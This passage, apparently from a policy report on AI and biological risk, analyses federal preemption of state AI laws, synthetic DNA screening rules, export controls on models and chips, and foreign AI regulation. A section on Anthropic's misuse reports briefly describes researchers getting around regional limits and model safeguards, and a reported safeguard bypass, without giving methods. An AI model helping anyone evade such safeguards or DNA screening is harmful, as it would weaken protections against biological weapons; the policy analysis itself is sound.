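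For up to a year, no law would require a developer to follow its published safety framework. The gap would last longer if the Commerce Department missed its deadline and developers waited for its rules. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Developers would face both sets of rules only briefly, if at all.

Section 9(b) has no end date either. The bar in the June draft would have expired after three years, on the same day as the federal audits. The shared end date is sensible, because states would regain their power to require audits just as the federal ones stopped. But the federal audits could begin only after officials had licensed some auditors, so states would have lost that power for the full three years while the audits ran for only part of them.

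Bullock prefers a two-year limit to a three-year one. Arguing for it in November 2025, he noted that ChatGPT had not been publicly released three years earlier. A short limit would make Congress return to the subject, but it would leave developers unsure which rules would apply to models they were already planning. A federal floor needs no time limit, since states can respond to new dangers without waiting for it to expire.

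### Four state rules under three federal clauses

Suppose that a state passes three new laws after Congress has acted, and that one of its residents also brings an ordinary negligence suit.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium, as amended | Section 9(b) | Trahan's proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: developers publish whether each new model crossed their threshold for biological risk | Falls | Falls | Stands if it adds protection |
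| Audit: an outsider checks developers' biological safeguards twice a year | Falls | Falls | Probably stands, since the federal compliance audit is yearly |
| DNA screening: suppliers check each order and customer | Stands, unless it sets rules for the suppliers' software | Stands | Stands |
| Negligence: an injured person sues the developer for carelessly releasing a model | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands |

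The DNA-screening law regulates suppliers, not AI developers, so section 9(b) wouldn't affect it. The moratorium might have, because it also covered automated decision systems. Suppliers use software to decide which orders need a closer look, and a company that objected to a state's rules for that software could have argued that the rules regulated an automated decision system.

Federal law might displace the negligence suit, even though negligence law applies to everyone and so seems to fall within the exemption for generally applicable laws. Section 9(b) covers any "other requirement" as well as statutes, and the Supreme Court has treated jury verdicts as requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a federal ban on differing state requirements for medical devices also blocked injury suits over devices that the government had approved. A developer could argue that a verdict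 against it for failing to publish a warning amounts to a new duty to disclose.

The June draft expressly protected common-law remedies, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Congress should restore that protection, although even an explicit savings clause may not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the statute preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually. The clause should also state that federal duties are minimums and that complying with them does not prove a company took reasonable care.

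Another section of the bill would openly displace part of state injury law. It would protect licensed verification organizations from suits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, unless a victim could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could almost never sue the organization that had approved a model's safeguards, though they could still sue the developer.

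Section 9(b) would displace the safety plan and incident reports in Utah's HB 286. The child protection plan would survive under the clause for minors. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive because it isn't one of the three subjects.

Congress should add savings clauses for criminal investigations and public-health emergencies. If people fall ill and officials suspect that a model helped the attacker, the victims' state may need to learn quickly what output the user received. General laws on subpoenas and public health probably allow the state to request this information, but the federal statute should give a company's lawyers no reason to dispute that authority during an outbreak.

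### Deciding which law is more protective

Unless Congress names someone else, courts would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A developer could sue to block the state law, or wait for the state to sue and then argue that federal law overrides it. Either case could take years, and judges in different parts of the country could disagree. They would also have to compare biological safeguards without much expertise.

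The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could decide faster and with better technical advice, but would work for a department that promotes American industry and for a president who may oppose state AI laws. Congress could reduce the risk of bias by, for example, letting a state law stand unless the Under Secretary found within 90 days, with published reasons, that it was weaker than the federal rule or that developers could not obey both. The state or the developer could then challenge the decision in court.

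The statute also has to specify whether the official compares the laws as a whole or duty by duty. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to file an ordinary incident report, which is weaker than the 72 hours the FRONTIER Act would allow. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the federal bill as introduced does not. Comparing the laws as a whole would force the official to weigh whistleblower protections against reporting deadlines. Comparing them duty by duty would be simpler, because the federal deadline would displace California's while the state's whistleblower protections stayed in force.

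More disclosure is also not always more protective in biology. If a state required companies to publish the full results of their biological tests, residents would learn more about the danger, but so would anyone looking for a model that could help make a biological weapon. Congress could avoid favoring such a rule by defining "more protective" as reducing the risk of serious harm or giving the authorities earlier warning.

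### The $600 billion case for one rulebook

The most prominent industry estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He attributed about $561 billion (94%) of the savings to extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

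The estimate depends on CCIA's own strong assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Federal taxes take about 17% of what the economy produces, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, close to 1% of everything the country would produce in a decade. State AI laws might have an effect that large, but showing it would require independent evidence. Bullock judged in the same month that the state AI laws then in force put no significant burden on developers or deployers.

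Even if the figure were right, it would be of little use in judging a clause limited to frontier developers. CCIA estimated the effect of preempting state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) would leave many of those laws in force, so it could produce only part of the gain. The figure is also a saving for the federal budget, which leaves out the harm that state laws prevent. Industry has a better argument that conflicting duties are costly, but Congress could remove the conflicts without taking away the states' power to require more safety.

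### What lapses in January

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors had also split the June draft into 11 bills, and none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena. Obernolte hoped at the time to combine them for a vote in December. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals that hasn't become law by then, including Trahan's floor, will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

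Executive Order 14365 doesn't lapse, and the FTC can still adopt its statement. The state laws also stay in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect two days before the old Congress ends.

Democrats will control both houses in January, but Jung argues that preempting state AI laws will require bipartisan compromise. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a federal minimum standard because it let stricter state laws stand, Democrats would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

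## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

People who disagree about how to regulate AI developers often agree that companies selling synthetic DNA should check what they sell and to whom. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require these checks, known as synthesis screening. Life scientists, national-security experts and former White House officials also signed it, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace orders, and they called their letter "a rare moment of agreement", as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports.

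### A check that works for any model

Suppliers screen orders just before a digital design becomes a physical molecule, so screening works the same way whichever model produced the design. The supplier doesn't need to know whether the customer used a chatbot with strong safeguards, an open-weight model at home or a biological design tool from a university abroad. A screening law also doesn't have to rely on a threshold for training computation, because such a threshold would miss most design tools.

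AI companies have a selfish reason to support screening because it costs them very little. The burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. Several suppliers also want a law. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among those endorsing S. 3741, the main Senate bill on screening. Companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for it too. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argues that screening serves both security and economic interests, an unusual alignment that probably explains the support from both parties.

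### From the order to the records

The supplier first uses software to compare the order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA that contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. It also checks the customer. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework required suppliers to confirm that the person placing the order belonged to a legitimate institution and had a real need for the material. Suppliers also had to check that the institution legally existed and had a plausible use for synthetic DNA.

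If the software finds a match, an employee looks into the customer and the intended use before the supplier decides whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a worrying sequence, so a match alone doesn't justify a refusal. If the employee can't resolve the concern, the supplier should report the order to the authorities. If it only refuses the order, the customer can try again and nobody else learns of the attempt. The supplier also keeps a record of the order, which may be useful years later if somebody falls ill.

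Companies devised most of the screening for synthetic DNA orders themselves. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a virus by chemical synthesis. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later wrote a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who leads a DNA supplier that screens, calls the result "largely an honor system". Consortium members have agreed to follow the protocol, but no one can force other companies to do so.

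AI also makes the sequence check harder because it can help design sequences unlike anything in nature. A list of known pathogens is less useful for judging these, so screeners increasingly have to work out what a sequence would do. That broader test was due to take effect under the 2024 framework on 13 October 2026. On 2 October, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

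### The November 2026 policy

The White House replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The new policy was 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy any synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.

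To be certified, a supplier must use a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the old framework, suppliers declared their own compliance and kept records for three years, according to guidance that Rutgers University gave its researchers. The minimum length for screening was 200 nucleotides and was due to fall to 50 in October 2026.

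NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and run realistic tests on screeners and suppliers. Independent testing is a big improvement on self-declaration. The tests should include sequences chosen by people who didn't compile the list, so that mistakes in the list can be found.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Only suppliers report suspicious orders now, but under the policy screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

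An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NTI adds that the policy ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Because these penalties fall on the buyer, they give universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, but they do little to punish a careless supplier beyond the loss of its certification.

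Experts cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gave the policy qualified support. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy covers only newly made machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She also warns that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

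The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, with the last deadline on about 11 October 2027. NIST has much to do by then, and its duties depend on available funding, which Endy doubts is assured. If NIST certified too few suppliers in time, officials would have to choose between delaying the rule and holding up legitimate research. The old framework's missing guidance suggests that this could happen.

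### Buyers without federal money

Because NSTM-6 is a funding condition, it doesn't apply to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals such as the user in the earlier example. A supplier might screen their orders anyway, but NTI points out that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers aren't required to screen the private customers' orders. The policy says only that agencies should carry it out in a way that encourages screening of all orders.

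Even so, the condition could change much of the market. In a 2024 podcast transcribed by Podchaser, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Center for Health Security, said that federally funded organisations made up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refused certification would lose access to those customers.

Suppose a supplier sells $20 million of DNA a year, earns a 10% profit before paying for screening, and would have to spend $500,000 a year to meet the federal standard. If three-quarters of its sales go to federally funded customers, those customers bring in $1.5 million of profit, so certification is clearly worthwhile. If they account for only a tenth of sales, they bring in $200,000, and the supplier would do better to give them up. (The figures are invented, but they show why the condition works least well on suppliers with mostly private customers.)

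Suppliers that don't screen orders can charge less than competitors that pay for screening. Only a law that covers every supplier would remove that price advantage.

### S. 3741 and H.R. 10197

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a US Senate bill, would tie the duty to screen to the sale of synthetic DNA instead of to grant funding. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026, before NSTM-6 existed.

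| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Everyone in the United States |
| Suppliers | Those that want to sell to these recipients | All that make DNA and sell it to people in the United States; makers and resellers of synthesis machines |
| Regulator | NIST tests; federal agencies can cut off funding | Commerce Department writes the rules; NIST develops standards |
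| Reports | Flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI | Suppliers share information through a common system; no express duty to tell the police |
| Records | At least eight years | No period stated |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, with ineligibility for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation; court orders |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
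| State law | An executive policy can't repeal it | No clause on it |

The Senate bill covers far more buyers than the policy, but it is weaker because it has no explicit rules on how long suppliers must keep records or when they must alert the police. The Commerce Department could perhaps add both duties by rule, but a supplier might argue that Congress authorised only "screening protocols". The signatories of the June letter asked specifically for record-keeping, so Congress should write it into the bill.

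The maximum penalty may also be too low. In the example above, screening cost $500,000 a year. A supplier that thought only about money would comply to avoid a $750,000 penalty if it expected more than a two-thirds chance of having to pay in any year. A court order to stop the violation would be a stronger threat. The government would first have to discover the violation, which is why the bill's requirement for tests at random intervals is important. (The drafters should also correct the enforcement clause, which refers to a grace period in a paragraph that doesn't exist.)

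The public proposal for H.R. 10197 is less developed. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). This wording suggests that the bill could apply to exports as well as domestic sales. The bill has bipartisan support and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after it was introduced on 31 August. ChinaTalk describes a bipartisan House bill, probably this one, as narrower than the Senate's. The stated purpose does not specify who would regulate suppliers, what penalties they would face or whether stricter state laws would stand. Negotiators would have to agree on all three before merging the bills.

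NTI wants the next Congress to combine them early in 2027 and require verified screening by every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, for both foreign and American customers. The US Senate bill's definition covers resellers of machines, but not companies that only resell DNA or American suppliers that sell only abroad. Under NTI's plan, the Commerce Department would write the rules within a year, and NIST would test screeners on sequences that include AI-designed ones.

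A merged bill should also deal with NSTM-6. S. 3741 would replace only voluntary existing federal guidelines, and the new policy is compulsory for grantees. Suppliers could therefore need both federal certification under the policy and a separate finding that they complied with the statute. Congress could avoid this duplication by making a single certificate valid for both.

Some House members prefer not to regulate at all. The House Science Committee presents H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" through voluntary standards. House leaders brought the bill to the floor in July 2026 under a procedure normally used for uncontroversial bills. According to BillTrack50, the Senate received the bill on 21 July, and it would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031.

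Voluntary standards would help suppliers that want to screen but would not make the others do so. The funding in H.R. 3029 may be its most useful part, because NSTM-6 gives NIST a long list of tasks without guaranteeing any money for them. Congress could fund NIST's work through the bill and still require all suppliers to use the standards.

### What screening costs

The strongest objection to screening is its cost to suppliers and researchers. Software can check most orders automatically, but a highly paid employee has to review possible matches. In an older interview for WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper*, Gronvall pointed out that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed.

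Suppose one order in 100 needs two hours of review at $100 an hour. Review then costs an average of $2 per order, which is 1% of a $200 order. If the price fell to $20, it would be 10%, and a supplier competing on price would have a much stronger reason to skip the review. Voluntary screening is therefore likely to become harder to sustain as DNA gets cheaper.

Screening also delays research and sometimes loses the supplier a sale. Gammack says responsible companies accept this but may lose orders to competitors that don't screen. In a 2023 statement on earlier bills, the Center for Health Security likewise said that companies that screen bear costs that others avoid. A universal rule would stop careless suppliers from profiting by not screening.

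Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers, according to 王. The Senate bill would reduce this work by letting suppliers offer faster reviews to institutions with good records and by exempting clearly harmless sequences from customer checks. The faster reviews would help established universities most. A new company or community laboratory would have no record, so the Commerce Department should give such customers another way to prove they are legitimate.

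Large suppliers could also push for standards that are expensive for small competitors to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the policy's challenges and recommends expanding the market for independent screening services. A small supplier could then pay per order instead of building its own system. NIST would have to test those services carefully, since one weak screener could affect many suppliers.

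These costs seem modest compared with the harm from an epidemic, but nobody has measured how many attacks screening would prevent. The main arguments for screening are that it costs little and that it also works against people who don't use AI.

### Whether California could set the standard

California could require screening without waiting for Congress. According to Gammack, a California measure he identifies as Assembly Bill 1864 seeks requirements similar to those in S. 3741. He credits the state for acting but fears a patchwork of rules that would be hard to administer. The state's interest in screening predates the latest chatbots, since Gronvall testified for an earlier California screening bill in 2022.

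Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law, California could probably require that synthetic DNA delivered in the state come from suppliers that screen orders, as long as it treated in-state and out-of-state suppliers alike. It could also regulate suppliers based in California, including their sales to customers in other states.

A large supplier might then screen orders from the whole country, because it would already have paid for the software and running separate systems for different states would be inconvenient. But checking customers takes staff time on each difficult order, so the supplier could apply California's full customer checks only to Californian buyers. Automated screening would therefore spread to other states more easily than customer checks.

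Small suppliers might stop selling in California instead. If the supplier in the earlier example made 15% of its sales there, it would earn $300,000 from the state before the cost of screening, and would rather give up that market than spend $500,000. A supplier ten times as large would earn $3 million there and have good reason to stay. California's rule would thus work better on large companies, many of which already screen, than on the small ones that cause the most concern.

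A state rule on synthetic DNA therefore has less reach than one on frontier developers. California can raise standards among the main suppliers and give Congress a tested set of rules to copy, but it can't stop a supplier that avoids California from selling in other states.

S. 3741 would set a national minimum without expressly displacing stricter state laws. Courts would have to decide whether any state requirement conflicted with the federal scheme. The list of sequences that suppliers must screen for should be federal, but states could help with enforcement. The bill lets only the US attorney general sue, and Congress could give state attorneys general the same right when a supplier sells to people in their state.

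### Suppliers in other countries

A federal law would still not cover suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. Although this measures companies rather than orders, the share is too large for the United States to ignore.

The United States can reach some foreign suppliers through their American customers. Grantees under NSTM-6 have to use certified suppliers, so foreign companies that want their business have a reason to seek certification. The 2024 framework also covered research abroad if US federal agencies paid for it, according to the Center for Health Security (2025). S. 3741 would go further by covering anyone, in any country, who makes DNA and sells it to people in the United States. American courts might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no US assets, but blocking its sales would still hurt it.

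Hopkins argues that this access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives, without an international agreement. It probably would among exporters, but the effect would be weaker on companies that sell only in their own country, and even an exporter could screen only its American orders. The US rule should therefore require suppliers to screen all their customers as a condition of selling to Americans. Suppliers might object to American control over their sales elsewhere, so the requirement would be easier to defend if other governments had similar rules.

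Several governments are working on screening measures. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses customers as well as suppliers and invites comments on possible further measures. Addressing customers is useful because a university can refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, even one abroad. But the guidance, like the industry protocol, relies on people being willing to follow it.

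The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would treat synthetic DNA and RNA as sensitive products and create a common framework for checking customers and reporting suspicious orders, according to Mediafax's *Liderii OpenAI, Google și Microsoft cer reguli urgente*. The EU had no uniform law on these purchases when the June letter appeared. An EU-wide rule makes more sense than 27 national ones because suppliers can sell throughout the single market.

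Hopkins also counts New Zealand among the jurisdictions with parallel efforts. New Zealand is too small to change how the world's suppliers behave through its purchases alone, so it benefits more from recognising a standard that larger markets already use. Hopkins recommends that the United States align its rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization. This would let a supplier prepare for one set of tests instead of four. Each government could still decide which customers to refuse and where to send reports.

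American and European rules together would leave few exporters with a good reason not to screen, but they might still not be enough. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 34% of suppliers are in China, screening by every supplier elsewhere would reach only 66%. To exceed 80%, more than two-fifths of China's suppliers would have to screen too. Some may already do so, but those that sell only in China have no US sales to lose, so the Chinese government would probably have to require screening.

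## Governing models, users and suppliers in other countries

The US government has little legal power over a Chinese DNA supplier that sells only in China, or over many AI developers and users abroad. It can still give orders to an American developer whose model is used in another country, and it can act against an American who uses a foreign model, though perhaps not against that model's developer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it, so governments can only control the laboratory work that follows and act against people who run or host copies.

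| Situation | What US federal law can reach | What a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign user of an American model | The developer, through export controls and any safety duties Congress passes | Safety duties on developers that operate in the state |
| An American user of a foreign model | The user; the developer's American sales and assets; app stores and other distributors | Prosecution of the user; duties on companies that sell in the state; limits on its own agencies' use |
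| A published open-weight model | People who run it; American websites that host it; DNA orders and laboratories | Prosecution of users; inspection of laboratories in the state |

The Constitution limits states' role in foreign affairs. They may not make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for some agreements with foreign governments. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that discouraged state agencies from buying from companies active in Burma, because the law interfered with sanctions that Congress had left to the president. A state law that barred developers from serving a particular country would probably meet the same objection.

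States have more freedom to cooperate on technical matters. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and a federal court upheld the arrangement in 2020. California could probably also accept a British institute's test report as evidence that a developer had kept its safety promises.

### Users in countries where a model is not on sale

Some developers refuse to serve certain countries. Anthropic's terms exclude China, Iran and Russia, among others, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (2026). Five case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe in more detail the scientists mentioned earlier who got around these limits. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and did not accuse them of intending harm.

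Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but one operator, whose service supplied dozens of researchers, was back within days. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some useful for both medicine and weapons. Regional limits therefore don't keep determined users out, and most of the people they are meant to exclude are doing harmless work.

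The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards confined a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mainly provided clerical help with analysis and planning. In another, a more capable model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. In two more, the safeguards allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules.

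Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, in which a company checks who customers are and what they do before giving them access. These checks are a better basis for granting access than location. In the case described earlier, the attacker was an American who connected through a foreign server, so a company relying on a regional limit would have misjudged where the danger was.

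But identity checks wouldn't have resolved Anthropic's own cases. At least one researcher worked at an institution the company considered credible, and a government weapons programme could easily give its scientists genuine credentials. A company can confirm that an institute exists, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know what other work it does. The government could warn developers about particular institutions, provided that those listed by mistake could appeal. Small laboratories in poor countries would also need a way to qualify. Otherwise, a programme designed to stop weapons work would mostly exclude people without well-known employers.

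Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account because the company withheld the details they would need. It also chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how common such use is. They are still rare evidence of how real users behave, and Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published anything similar.

### The export order of June 2026

The US government imposed a much stricter limit in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

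The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses of a kind other models share. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use one of the models, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

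The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a chatbot user receives its answers but never the model itself. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that the order targeted the models rather than particular answers, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access alone does not count as a release. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also treats the government's authority as unsettled.

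Rozenshtein, who had joined Ball in arguing for federal control of AI safety, called the directive a "standardless export letter". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His company had also been affected, having delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

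The order showed that the federal government can get a model switched off within hours, which could be invaluable in an emergency. But nationality is a poor test of danger. The order applied to a Canadian vaccine researcher in Boston, while an American planning an attack would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. For biology, Congress would do better to authorise temporary limits on specific model abilities, with published criteria and a quick appeal.

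### Controls on model weights and chips

The US government has also tried to apply export controls to models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of the most capable closed models. The rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

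The exemption followed a general principle of export law, which mostly does not control published information. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its model to a foreign customer, but not to publish it worldwide. As a safeguard against biological misuse, the rule would have covered the copies that developers already guarded most carefully. It might have discouraged some sales abroad and would have made unauthorised transfers easier to punish.

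Before controlling an emerging technology, US officials must consider whether other countries are developing it, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would actually limit its spread. Cremean (2026) applies this three-part test to AI and concludes that export controls have marginal benefits at best. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track equipment by serial number. This claim is too broad, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off foreign customers. The claim is much more convincing for model weights that anyone can copy.

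Advanced chips are physical, so governments can control them more easily. American policy on selling them to China has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records that show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Some members of Congress want to ban both sales and remote access permanently.

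These controls affect large language models far more than biological design tools. Suppose an H200 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its rated speed. Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train:

2.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 64,000 chip-days

A thousand chips could train a specialised biological model in about two months, but would need nearly eight years to train a language model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Chip controls can therefore slow a country's frontier developers, but they would have to be almost perfect to stop a laboratory there from training a specialised biological model. They also do nothing about models that already exist.

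### Foreign models on the home market

Americans can use AI models developed in other countries. Federal prosecutors can charge someone who uses a foreign chatbot to plan an attack, just as they could if the chatbot were American, but they will have more trouble getting the conversations. A foreign developer with no office or assets in the United States can ignore a subpoena, and its government may refuse to help.

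Congress can restrict the distribution of foreign AI models in the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. A similar law could bar them from carrying foreign chatbots that fail tests for biological misuse risk. The president has less power to do this alone, because a statute exempts information from his emergency powers over foreign trade. Courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok.

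U.S. states can apply their safety laws to foreign companies that do business with their residents, although enforcing a fine abroad would be hard. They can also ban a model from government devices, as several did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. But a federal judge blocked Montana's statewide ban on TikTok, partly because it intruded on foreign affairs.

The European Commission has a stronger position. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative there. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600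 million, or 600 times the largest fine under California's SB 53.

Most leading developers follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must prove their compliance in another way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Signatories define levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. These estimates would give governments some time to strengthen DNA screening, for example, before a more dangerous model appears.

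The Commission's power depends on developers wanting access to the European market. A developer that doesn't want to meet its demands can keep a model out of Europe, which protects Europeans from local misuse but not from an epidemic that starts elsewhere. Like the American laws on frontier developers, the Act largely misses biological design tools. Its strictest duties are presumed to apply above 10²⁵ training operations, more than four times what Evo 2 used.

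### China's rules

China regulates its own developers more closely than the United States does, but mostly for reasons other than biological misuse. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A recommended technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, most of which concern content, fairness and individual rights.

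Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese officials are increasingly worried about catastrophes too. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework includes biological weapons among AI's risks and states that people could misuse open models. But the framework is not binding, and China's binding rules don't require developers to test specifically for biological uplift.

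Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, voluntarily pledged in December 2024 to test models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a release. One red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous hacking and self-replication abilities but has not published the results.

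Zhang and colleagues want China to make such frameworks compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risks. Chinese regulators already assess chatbots before release and could add a biological test to that procedure. The test would be less effective against models that companies publish for download, because the Interim Measures exempt models that developers don't offer to the public in China. China could therefore regulate its domestic chatbots strictly and still be the source of an open-weight model that anyone abroad can run.

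### Whether to publish a model's parameters

People who otherwise agree about biological risk disagree about open-weight models. Supporters point out that outside scientists can examine a published model without the developer's permission, repeat each other's experiments and test safeguards whose effectiveness a company might exaggerate. A hospital can run the model on its own computers instead of sending patient data to another company. Universities and poorer countries can adapt it to diseases that large companies neglect.

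Published models are also harder to take away. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, customers around the world lost them on the same evening because of a dispute in Washington. A laboratory with its own copy of a published model could have kept using it. During an epidemic, scientists designing a vaccine need tools that a distant company or government can't cut off.

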